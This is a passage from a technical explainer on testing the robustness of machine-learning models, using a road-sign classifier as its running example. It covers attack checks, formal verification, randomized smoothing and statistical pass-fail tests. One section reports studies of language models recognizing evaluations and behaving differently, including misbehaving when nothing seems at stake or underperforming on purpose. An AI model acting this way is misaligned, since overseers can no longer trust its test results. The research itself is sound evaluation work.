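- the agreement in direction between a one-step and a many-step attack
- the agreement between successive steps of a many-step attack
- the agreement between the gradient at the image and at the nearest point where the answer changes

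The two that compare attack directions or successive steps worked best, and the last one worked worst. Agreement is measured as cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The last column of the table shows the agreement between one-step and many-step attacks. This score separates the two defences that mask their gradients from the model trained on many-step attacks, but the undefended model scores as low as the worse of those two defences. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust a good robustness result, but is of little use without one. Gomes adds that the values depend on the type of network, so each type needs its own reference model.

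A more direct approach is to test the attack itself. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) plant a weakness in the model and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, they replace only the network's last layer, training the new one to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered by the maximum amount allowed. Every copy altered by the maximum now changes the model's answer, so a successful attack is certain to exist. An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

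The attacks used to evaluate 11 of 13 published defences failed a test of whether they could find a planted weakness. One attack found it in only 4% of cases because of a flaw in the evaluation code. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the flaw and let the attack take more steps, the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

Passing the check is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient, and two flawed evaluations still passed. In one, the attack pushed the model away from its own answer rather than away from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The check could not catch this because the modified model classifies every undisturbed image correctly. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

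Checking the attack also matters more when a model passes the robustness test than when it fails. An image that fools the model proves a weakness, however poor the attack that found it. Four of the improved attacks missed the 95% mark but still broke the defences they targeted. A tester who runs the attack first and finds enough such images can therefore fail the model without checking the attack.

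Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026) runs the diagnostics before the attacks, as a screen that takes seconds per model. The screen flagged two of ten image models. One was a 2020 defence by Wong and colleagues that had shown no clear signs of masking in Gomes's tests, so either the screen raised a false alarm or Gomes missed a case. When the screen flags a model, Talluri's program runs attacks chosen for that model. This is better than refusing the model, because the flag casts doubt on the measurement without showing that the model is weak.

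### Models that recognize a test

A language model can also undermine a test by behaving differently when its input looks like an evaluation. Several groups have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

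A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily act on that recognition, and the evidence on whether models do is conflicting. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with test awareness significantly changed the safety behaviour of open reasoning models, though the effect differed between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. According to Bharadwaj's summary of their work, the company Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute found that newer open models more often remark that they may be under evaluation, and that this inflates their measured safety.

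However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues inserted or deleted such remarks in the written reasoning of open models. The edits had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

These results may not contradict each other, because a model's written remarks are a poor guide to what happens inside it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied. At least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no awareness in words, and the correlation between the internal signal and the words stayed below 0.19. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add a certain kind of annotation to code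 more often during tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between test and real use remained. In a smaller replication with another model, the gap was 65.3 points. The experiments on internal activity have the opposite weakness, since they may change more than a model's awareness of tests.

A model that recognizes a simulation is a worse problem for a gate than a weak attack, because it puts both passes and failures in doubt. A weak attack can only make a model look too good, but Li and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes a simulation may also behave badly because nothing real is at stake, or deliberately do worse on a test of its abilities.

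Nobody has established how low test recognition must be for results to be safe to use, but at least one evaluator has treated low recognition as a prerequisite. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked on being evaluated that the results were unreliable. A gate that depends on behavioural tests needs a rule for cases like this, where the model neither passes nor fails. The cautious rule is to withhold approval until somebody finds a better test.

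### Screening questions instead of models

Validity checks can also apply to single questions, as in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. The study asks a model to produce something with a stated property and then asks the same model whether the property is there. A model might have to give a correct answer with a faulty explanation, for example, and later judge whether the explanation is faulty. The dataset has 3,951 such cases from ten models. Each case has to pass the checks that apply to it before it counts:

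| Check | Applies to | Share of cases removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model names a single concept behind the question | All tests | 15.25% |
| The model answers the original question correctly | Tests based on multiple-choice benchmarks | 13.00% |
| "None of the above" is a sensible extra option | The test that adds this option | 25.17% |
| The model agrees to write the requested explanation | Tests of explanations | 7.63% |

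A puzzle that asks which of three books is leftmost shows the reason for the third check. The three options cover every possibility, so "None of the above" could never be right, and a model that did not choose it would not be inconsistent. The fourth check removed a case in which GPT-5.2 refused to write a deliberately wrong explanation.

Each percentage is a share of the cases that reached that check. These sets of cases differ, and one case can fail several checks, so the four percentages cannot be added to get a total.

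Removing these cases makes the remaining ones meaningful, but it also changes what the score measures. According to the study, harder questions may drop out, and this effect may differ between models. Suppose two models each face 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Both are consistent on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, so both would score 70% on the full set. Both also answer all the easy questions correctly, but the stronger model answers 40 of the hard ones correctly and the weaker model only 10.

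- Stronger model: (45 + 20) / 90 = 72%
- Weaker model: (45 + 5) / 60 = 83%

The weaker model appears more consistent only because the check removed most of its hard questions, just as the weak sign classifier appeared more robust. Readers need to know how many questions remain for each model. For a fair comparison, the tester can also score the models on the questions they were all eligible for, although this set will be smaller and probably easier.

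The same thing happens when a gate screens whole models. If only robust models go on to the response-time test, the published times cover only robust models, so nobody can use them to find out whether robustness makes a model slower.

### Priority, and whether one pass predicts another

One metric can take priority over another even when each can be measured separately. Talluri's framework includes deployment gates that require attacks hidden in web pages or in the documents an AI agent retrieves to succeed less than 5% of the time. A tester could measure the agent's accuracy and speed without knowing that figure. The gate reflects a judgement that a higher success rate for these attacks would be unacceptable.

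Corso and colleagues set no thresholds because the acceptable failure rate depends on how a system is used. They contrast aviation, which permits only tiny failure rates, with medicine, where people accept much higher ones if the alternative is also risky. A scheme that puts robustness first should therefore name the harm it is meant to prevent.

A first test would be more useful if it also predicted the later results. If robust models nearly always did well on the other metrics, a tester could skip some of those tests, and stopping at the first failure would lose little information.

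Corso and colleagues looked for such relationships in 2023, in more than 500 image models. The models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classified land use in satellite images, or detected breast cancer in images of tissue. The study covered five metrics:

- clean accuracy
- robustness to changed conditions, such as a different hospital or a later year
- robustness to attack
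- calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- detection of inputs unlike those the model was built for

For most pairs of metrics, R² was below 0.2, meaning that a linear fit on one metric explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The clearest exception was calibration and robustness to changed conditions, which were positively correlated in all three tasks. Clean accuracy and robustness to attack had a weak negative correlation. Some other relationships appeared in only one task.

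The study divided accuracy under changed conditions by clean accuracy, which removes much of any relationship between the two and explains part of this independence. The undivided accuracies rose together in the animal and satellite tasks. Corso and colleagues also subtracted each training-method family's average before calculating the correlations, so a buyer comparing models from different families might see stronger correlations. But robustness to one change in conditions, measured by undivided accuracy, only weakly predicted robustness to another.

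Newer, narrower measurements do not make prediction look any easier. Talluri tested ten image models from a leaderboard covering attacks that change every pixel slightly. The models' robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower under the worst of several kinds of attack. This evidence is rough because the abstract uses the same figure for a different gap. Similarly, in Florez-Zela's driver-monitoring benchmark, models with nearly equal clean scores differed widely under disturbance.

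The consistency study found that more consistent models tended to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes more often. Across 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, an increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, after adjusting for scores on a medical exam benchmark. The association appeared between models but not within a single model, so it rests on a small number of models and does not show that consistency causes mistakes. Still, a developer who used consistency as a stand-in for medical reliability could have chosen the worse model.

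Because these relationships are so weak, a robustness pass cannot replace any of the later tests, and a failure is weak evidence of how the model would have done on them.

### What a failure allows the tester to withhold

Applied to the four tests for the sign classifier, the three grounds give different answers at different points in the chain:

| Earlier result | Later test | What the tester may withhold |
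|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy below 85% | Bad weather | The test, because the model cannot pass it |
| Clean accuracy from 85% to just under 95% | Bad weather | Approval only |
| The attack misses planted weaknesses | Tampering | A pass, though a failure still counts |
| Bad-weather result below 85% | Tampering | Approval only |
| Tampering result below 70% | Response time | Approval only |

When one metric depends on another by definition, a tester can cancel the later test only if the earlier result already settles it. When the dependence is a matter of validity, the tester can disregard the later result, and can skip the test if no possible outcome would be informative. Florez-Zela's parity check, which came before the timing, was a check of validity. When the dependence is a matter of priority, failing the first metric justifies refusing to release the model, but the maker can still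 run the later test. Timing a classifier that stickers fool, for example, would show the maker whether the next version has a speed problem as well.

A developer with little money may stop testing at the first failure to limit costs, even if the remaining metrics don't depend on the one that failed. The record should then list the remaining results as unknown, not as failures.

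## How a robustness test yields a pass or a fail

The maker of the sign classifier has set thresholds of 85% for bad weather and 70% for tampering, and needs tests that produce numbers to compare with them. A tester can disturb the photographs and count the errors, prove that no disturbance of a given size changes the answer, or estimate from random samples how often the answer changes. These methods can give different numbers for the same model, and a proof attempt can end without a result.

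### Trying corruptions and attacks

The simplest test needs only a model and some labelled photographs. The tester alters the photographs and counts the correct answers. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, give each perturbation a scale of severity, for example from 0 (none) to 5 (most severe). A setting s might be contrast at level 2, scaling at level 4 and blur at level 2. If p_s(x) is the image x altered in this way, the robustness score is

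> r(s) = (number of images with f(p_s(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / n

The model passes at that setting if r(s) reaches the threshold.

Testing one perturbation at a time can miss failures. A lane detector may work in fog alone and with motion blur alone, but fail when both are present. Three perturbations with six levels each, including zero, give 6³ = 216 settings: 1 with no perturbation, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. If the order in which the tester applies them matters, there are 916.

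Arif and colleagues therefore run only the settings with one or two disturbances and predict the results for the rest. Disturbances often interact, so a tester can't reliably multiply their separate scores, as would be possible if they acted independently (0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would give about 0.50). The program instead trains a second model on the measured scores. On five image and language tasks, this method estimated overall robustness with an error below 7% and needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model under test.

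That makes it a good way to find dangerous combinations, but a poor basis for the final decision. The overall figure is an average across settings, so it can look acceptable even when the model fails in fog with blur. The error is also large compared with the one percentage point by which the sign classifier passed its weather test. The tester should measure any setting that the decision depends on.

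An attack searches for a disturbance that makes the model fail, rather than applying a fixed one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step attack, starts from a random point within the permitted range, follows the gradient and, after each step, pulls back any change that exceeds the limit. The changes can be tiny. *When to Trust AI* shows a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changed the model's answer from a red traffic light to a green one.

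Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A mathematical proof gives a lower limit. Tobler and colleagues measured both on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Their attacks failed to change the model's answer on about 97.5% of the images, and they could prove that no attack of the permitted size would succeed on 95.7%. The model would therefore pass a threshold of 95% and fail one of 98%, but neither method could show whether it meets a threshold of 97%.

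### Following one image through formal verification

Formal verification takes the whole network, an image, a range of permitted changes to the image, and the answer the network must give. It ends with a proof that the network gives that answer throughout the range, a counterexample, or neither. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time.

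Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization*, describe a procedure that moves from quick checks to slow ones. Applied to a photograph of a stop sign in which every pixel value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, it would go as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the unaltered photograph. If the answer is wrong, the image fails.
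2. Attack the photograph with PGD. If the attack changes the answer, the image fails.
3. Calculate a cheap bound on the network's output. If "stop" is certain to keep the highest score, the image passes and the procedure ends.
4. Give the remaining images to a slower, more exact solver. If it finds a proof, the image passes. Otherwise the image counts as not verified.

The procedure is a chain of prerequisites, since an image reaches the solver only if the classifier labels it correctly, the attack fails and the fast bound is inconclusive. Unlike the maker's four tests, this one can end early with a pass.

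A small piece of an example network from *When to Trust AI* shows how the cheap bound works and why it can fail. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 7. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, which gives an upper bound on y of 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, too high to prove the requirement. But the requirement holds, because the actual maximum of y is 6. The two can't both equal 2 at once, because z₁ equals 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ equals 2 only when x₂ is −1.

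Splitting the range of x₂ in two fixes the proof. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, z₁ is at most 2 and z₂ at most 1, so y is at most 5. When x₂ is between −1 and 0, z₁ is at most 1 and z₂ at most 2, so y is at most 7. The requirement holds in both halves, so it holds over the whole range. This method is called branch and bound. Its weakness is that a hard problem may need many splits, each of which can double the number of cases.

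Xu and colleagues use a solver based on a related idea, which treats some of the ReLUs as switches that are either on or off and considers both possibilities. To save time, the solver handles at most 50 additional ReLUs exactly and approximates the rest, so an image that fails this last step may still be robust.

Unverified images can decide the outcome of a gate. Suppose the maker of the sign classifier puts 1,000 photographs through the procedure:

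| Step | Fail | Pass | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed photograph | 30 | 0 | 970 |
| Attack | 90 | 0 | 880 |
| Cheap bound | 0 | 700 | 180 |
| Solver | 0 | 120 | 60 |

The true robust accuracy is at least 82% and at most 88%. If the threshold is 85%, whether the model passes depends on how the test counts the last 60 photographs. Xu and colleagues count such images as not certifiable, which is cautious, but a robust model can then fail because the solver ran out of time. The maker should therefore set the time limit and the counting rule before seeing the results.

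### Networks that verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures the progress of these verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven programs on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds of the kind described above with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

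A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for an undecided case, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raised a program's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right. The organizers usually did not know the right answer in advance. When two programs disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a working counterexample. A false proof could therefore escape the penalty if no other program found a counterexample.

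The competition covered networks of very different sizes:

| Task | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Checking the stability of a drone controller | 275 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Classifying small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 |
| Recognizing traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million |
| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million |
| Generating road images with a vehicle at a set distance | 500,000–68 million |
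| Classifying large photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million |

The list shows which networks the programs were tested on, but the programs did not necessarily settle every problem on the large ones. The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to difficulty. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary, whereas some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values.

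Levy and Perl write that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit looks too low, since competitors now attempt larger networks, but the pair's broader point about modern architectures holds. The vision transformers had only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Language models use the same basic architecture with billions of parameters.

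If a gate requires a proof, whoever runs it also has to check how the program reached its verdict. SobolBox, which came last, searches for violations by sampling, and its developer describes its "no violation" result as high-confidence but unsound. Another entrant, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without access to the network's weights, and it works with almost any architecture. The certificate applies to a new system built around the network. This system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, uses the network to classify them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).

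If 99% of the noisy copies of a stop sign come out as "stop", a slight change to the original photograph cannot overturn the vote. The altered photograph's noisy copies mostly resemble those of the original, so the vote shares can move only a little. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formula for the distance within which the answer is safe:

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

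Here pA is a lower confidence limit on the winning answer's share of the vote, and pB is an upper confidence limit on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 99% lies to the left of 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326.

With only two classes, pB is 1 − pA. Because the curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(pB) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99:

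> R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

If pA is only 0.90, the radius falls to 0.64. Stronger noise raises σ but lowers pA, because the noisy copies are harder to classify.

The tester then calculates the certified accuracy at the required distance, which is the share of photographs that the system reads correctly and whose radius is at least that distance. Since the vote shares come from samples, each certificate has a small probability of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance.

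A radius of 1.16 is a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who alters all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph equally can change each by 0.021 before reaching the limit, or about 5 of the usual 255 brightness levels. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the figure is 0.003, which is less than one level. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that, when an attacker may change every one of d values by up to a fixed amount, a Euclidean certificate of radius R guarantees safety only if that amount is no more than R/√d. A pass therefore has to be stated with the type of distance as well as its size.

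The certificate also covers only the voting system, so it does not apply if the maker installs the plain classifier in cars because it is faster. Voting may require thousands of classifications per photograph. Cullen and colleagues point out that these can run in parallel, but a small computer in a car may not have the capacity, and the sign classifier must also pass a response-time test.

### Certified accuracy in practice

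Another type of certificate uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose "stop" scores 9, "yield" is next with 6, and the gap between them can shrink by at most 10 per unit of change in the input. A change of size 0.25 can shrink the gap by at most 2.5, so "stop" stays ahead. At a size of 0.35 the limit is 3.5, which is more than the gap of 3, so the guarantee no longer holds. Calculating the bound takes time, but the tester does it only once per network and can then certify each answer almost instantly.

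In 2025, Tobler and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy from this method was 95.7% for handwritten digits at a distance of 0.3, and 78.1% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a distance of 0.141. A distance of 0.141 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 36 of 255 levels, or every value in the photograph by less than one level. A gate with a threshold of 85% would refuse even the best CIFAR-10 model, at a perturbation that few people would notice. A lower threshold would let it through, but the buyer's guarantee would cover only changes much smaller than a sticker.

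### Estimating a failure rate with RoMA and gRoMA

Some buyers care less about the worst possible disturbance than about how often ordinary ones cause an error. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), which Levy and Perl use as the basis of their two-stage certification scheme, estimates that rate for a single input:

1. Make random altered copies of the input, with no change larger than a set limit.
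2. Run the model on each copy and record its confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, stretch or compress the scale with a Box–Cox transformation and check again.
4. Use the average and the standard deviation of the scores to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence crosses the threshold for failure.

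Suppose the scores for copies of one photograph average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and an error occurs at 0.50. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution exceeds it about once in 3.5 million cases. The tester may have made only a thousand copies, none of which came near failing. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the range the tester observed.

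gRoMA extends the estimate to a whole category, such as stop signs. It draws random photographs of stop signs, applies RoMA to each one that the model reads correctly, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical formula, then supplies a margin of error, which for 1,000 photographs at 99% confidence is nearly 5 percentage points. Because gRoMA leaves out photographs that the model misreads undisturbed, clean accuracy needs a test of its own.

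Levy and Perl describe a comparison between RoMA and an exact method, which divides the range of inputs into ever smaller regions until each has a definite answer. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, the two methods' results differed by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On slightly larger networks, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours. The agreement is reassuring for a gate that tolerates failures in a few percent of cases. It cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion, because an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be far larger than that rate. Levy and Perl adopt this target from aviation in their example of an automatic braking system.

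For language models, the assumption of normality can fail. When testers replaced random characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the Anderson–Darling test even after the transformation. In two cases where an exhaustive count was possible, the estimates were still close to the true values (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). But without normality, the method no longer offers a formal guarantee.

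In such cases, Levy and Perl suggest redefining the perturbation, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, which usually produces normal scores. The resulting certificate is valid but supports a different claim, so a company worried about typing errors would learn only how its model handles synonyms.

RoMA is also designed to measure the risk of errors caused by random noise, not those caused by an attacker. An attacker who searches for an error may easily find one that random noise would produce only once in a billion tries.

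### PROSAC

A statistical test can also assess robustness to attacks. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's adversarial risk as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. The maximum risk is the adversarial risk when the attack's settings, such as the number and size of its steps, are the most damaging.

The tester chooses two limits, the highest acceptable risk (α) and the highest acceptable probability of a false pass (ζ, zeta). A model that passes is called (α, ζ)-safe. With α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05, a model whose true maximum risk is above 10% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

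The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe. The tester attacks n images and records r, the share of attacks that succeed. The p-value then limits the probability of seeing so few successes if the true risk were above α. When r is below α, the formula is

> p = the smaller of exp(−n × h) and e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ nr)
>
> where h = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))

Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent attempts, each with success probability α, and e is about 2.718. The model passes if p is at most ζ.

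In a test on 1,000 images with a risk limit of 10%, a model passes if 75 attacks succeed (p is about 0.01) but fails if 85 succeed (p is about 0.17), although 8.5% is below the limit. The failing model may well be safe, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a risk above 10%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls false passes but not false refusals.

The model has to be safe under all the attack's settings, so the test uses the largest p-value over all of them. Trying every combination would take too long, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimization. This method fits a curve to the p-values found so far, then tries the settings where the curve plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. Since the search may miss the worst settings, the formal guarantee requires a p-value somewhat below ζ. In a trial on a small model, the search gave a higher and therefore more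 cautious p-value than a check of 100 combinations.

PROSAC was applied to nine models with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The models were ResNets, which build up an image's features from neighbouring pixels, and vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. In these tests, larger models were safer than smaller ones in both families, and vision transformers were safer than ResNets. Attacks with access to the model's internals did more damage than those without it, even when the permitted changes were smaller. Models trained on attacked images were generally safer, but less accurate on unaltered photographs.

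The last comparison can pass an inaccurate model, because an attack counts as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly. A model that misread every photograph would have zero risk and pass. Robust accuracy under the attack equals clean accuracy minus the risk. With a risk of 10%, a model with 97% clean accuracy has 87% robust accuracy, while one with 60% clean accuracy has only 50%. A gate built on PROSAC therefore needs a clean-accuracy test before it. A pass also covers only the named attack and the permitted size of change, and another attack might succeed more often.

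### Perturbing a prompt

A sentence has no small step comparable to changing a pixel value by 2 out of 255. Replacing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the request the same. Testers therefore usually define prompt perturbations by listing the permitted edits, such as misspellings, substituted words, paraphrases and formatting changes. Arif and colleagues mention a collection of more than thirty edits that preserve the meaning of prompts containing both ordinary language and code. The steering benchmark described earlier also includes versions of its questions translated into Chinese or encoded in Base64.

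Some certificates for text cover any edits up to a fixed number, including edits that change the meaning. Because "now" and "not" differ by one letter, such a certificate could reward a model for giving the same answer to two different requests. Using a list of edits that preserve meaning avoids this problem, but someone has to check that they do.

The tester also has to decide which answers count as the same. Two refusals worded differently should usually count as the same, so the tester first sorts the replies into categories such as "refused" and "complied".

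Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20% after minor changes in form that kept the meaning. An average refusal rate can hide these switches completely. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests both before and after rewording, but complies with a different five each time. Its refusal rate stays at 95%, even though its decision changed on 10 requests and it refused only 90 in both versions.

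Levy and Perl take the finding as proof that certification based on benchmarks can approve unsafe systems. That follows for a benchmark that uses a single wording of each request. A test that includes several wordings, and counts a request as safe only if the model refuses them all, would catch failures on those wordings but still miss failures on wordings that nobody thought to include.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

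Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, partly because an attacker may have altered the input before it was certified. If someone has altered a stop sign so that the classifier confidently reads it as a speed limit, the altered image can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable. A certificate therefore does not show whether anyone has tampered with the image.

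This objection is weaker before release than after it. In a test, the photographs have known labels, so the tester can measure certified accuracy by counting only the certificates that go with correct answers. Images seen on the road have no labels, which rules out this check while driving. A carmaker may reasonably use certified accuracy as a gate, but should not treat a certificate issued while driving as a sign that the image is genuine.

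Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them how much they must alter an input to change the model's answer, and recommend giving only trusted people access to them. They also warn that the usual distances measure some changes poorly. Turning a sign by a few degrees alters many pixels at once, so it can fall far outside the certified radius even though a driver would hardly notice.

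Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who know their limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that the people who rely on AI in industry often aren't specialists and may overestimate what a certificate covers. Both answers are predictions about how people will behave, and the paper has no measurements of whether certificates make users careless. The technical points do not depend on those predictions, and they are reason enough to state exactly which changes a gate's certificate covers.

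A certificate can also be false because the program that issued it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues examined a published certifier that uses Lipschitz bounds. They trained a digit classifier with no special protection, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the classifier behaved as before, but a bug made the certifier calculate a bound that was far too small. It certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified, so at most 1,318 of the 10,000 could have been robust.

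A second bug made the program certify any answer in which all classes had equal scores, and an attacker could search for inputs that produced such an answer. Rounding errors caused a third problem. The method was also flawed, because the certifier approached the Lipschitz bound from below and could stop before reaching it.

The replacement approaches the bound from above, and Tobler and colleagues proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On the digit classifier used for the earlier comparison of attacks and proofs, it certified 95.74% of the answers, against 95.76% for the old program. The new certifier handles only a simple type of network, and on CIFAR-10 its certified accuracy was 35.95%, less than half of the best figure from certifiers without proved code. It also leaves some rounding issues unresolved.

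Until proved certifiers can handle better networks, a tester who relies on other programs can at least attack the model within the certified distance. For the digit classifier with rescaled weights, one successful attack on a certified image would have exposed the fault.

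## How errors add up along a chain of tests

Even with bug-free programs, a tester can reach the wrong verdict, because the test photographs are only a sample of the signs that the classifier will encounter on the road. The tester may approve a poor model after an easy sample or refuse a good model after a hard one. Every extra gate makes a false refusal more likely, but it need not make a false approval more likely.

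### Testing one failure rate

Suppose a model must fail less than 1% of the time. The tester draws n photographs independently from the operational domain and passes the model only if it reads all of them correctly. A model with failure rate p does this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of a false pass at or below 5%, that probability must be at most 0.05 for a model that fails exactly 1% of the time:

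> 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 photographs without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation with 0.999 gives 2,995. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so aviation's limit of one in a billion would require about three billion trials. RoMA needs far fewer only because it assumes the scores follow a normal distribution.

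A pass in this test shows with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but the share of passing models that meet this limit can be much lower than 95%. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 90 fail 1% of the time and ten fail 0.2% of the time. About 4.5 of the 90 bad models pass. Each good model passes with probability 0.998²⁹⁹, or 55%, so about 5.5 good models pass. Nearly half of the models that pass therefore do not meet the limit.

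The 55% chance of passing is also a problem for honest developers, because a model that fails one-fifth as often as the requirement allows is refused almost as often as it passes. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model would have to fail on only about one in 2,800 photographs.

Factory inspectors face the same difficulty with batches of goods. They choose a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the largest number of defects they will tolerate. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, they commonly accept a 5% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, and may lower either figure if that error is costly. For the sign classifier, each of the following tests has a false-pass chance of at most 5% at a limit of 1%:

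| Failures allowed | Photographs needed | Chance that a model failing 0.2% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

The larger tests require more photographs, but they distinguish good models from bad ones more reliably. Bad models are no more likely to pass them.

### Four gates in a row

Suppose an adequate model passes each of four independent gates 90% of the time. It passes all four with probability

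> 0.9⁴ = 0.656

so the scheme refuses about one adequate model in three. To keep the overall figure at 90%, each gate would have to pass the model with probability 0.9^(1/4), or about 97.4%. In the table above, only the test with 1,049 photographs is that reliable for a model that fails 0.2% of the time. With ten gates at 90% each, the model would get through only 35% of the time.

Correlation between the test results changes these figures. If the model always passed all four tests or failed all four, it would get through 90% of the time. If its failures never coincided, it would get through 60% of the time. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would get through about 74% of the time.

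How errors add up depends on whether the random choice of test images affects a single model's results on different tests in the same way. Corso and colleagues measured something different, the correlation between metrics across many models. If the tester makes the foggy images from the same photographs as the clean test, an unusually hard set lowers both results, and the failures tend to coincide. If each test uses separate photographs, a given model's results are independent, even if models that do well on one test usually do well on the other.

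Sharing photographs between tests therefore reduces false refusals, but it also makes some bad models more likely to pass. Suppose a model just misses two requirements and has a 5% chance of passing the test for each. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.25%. If the same lucky sample can let it pass both, the chance may be as high as 5%.

### When approval requires every pass

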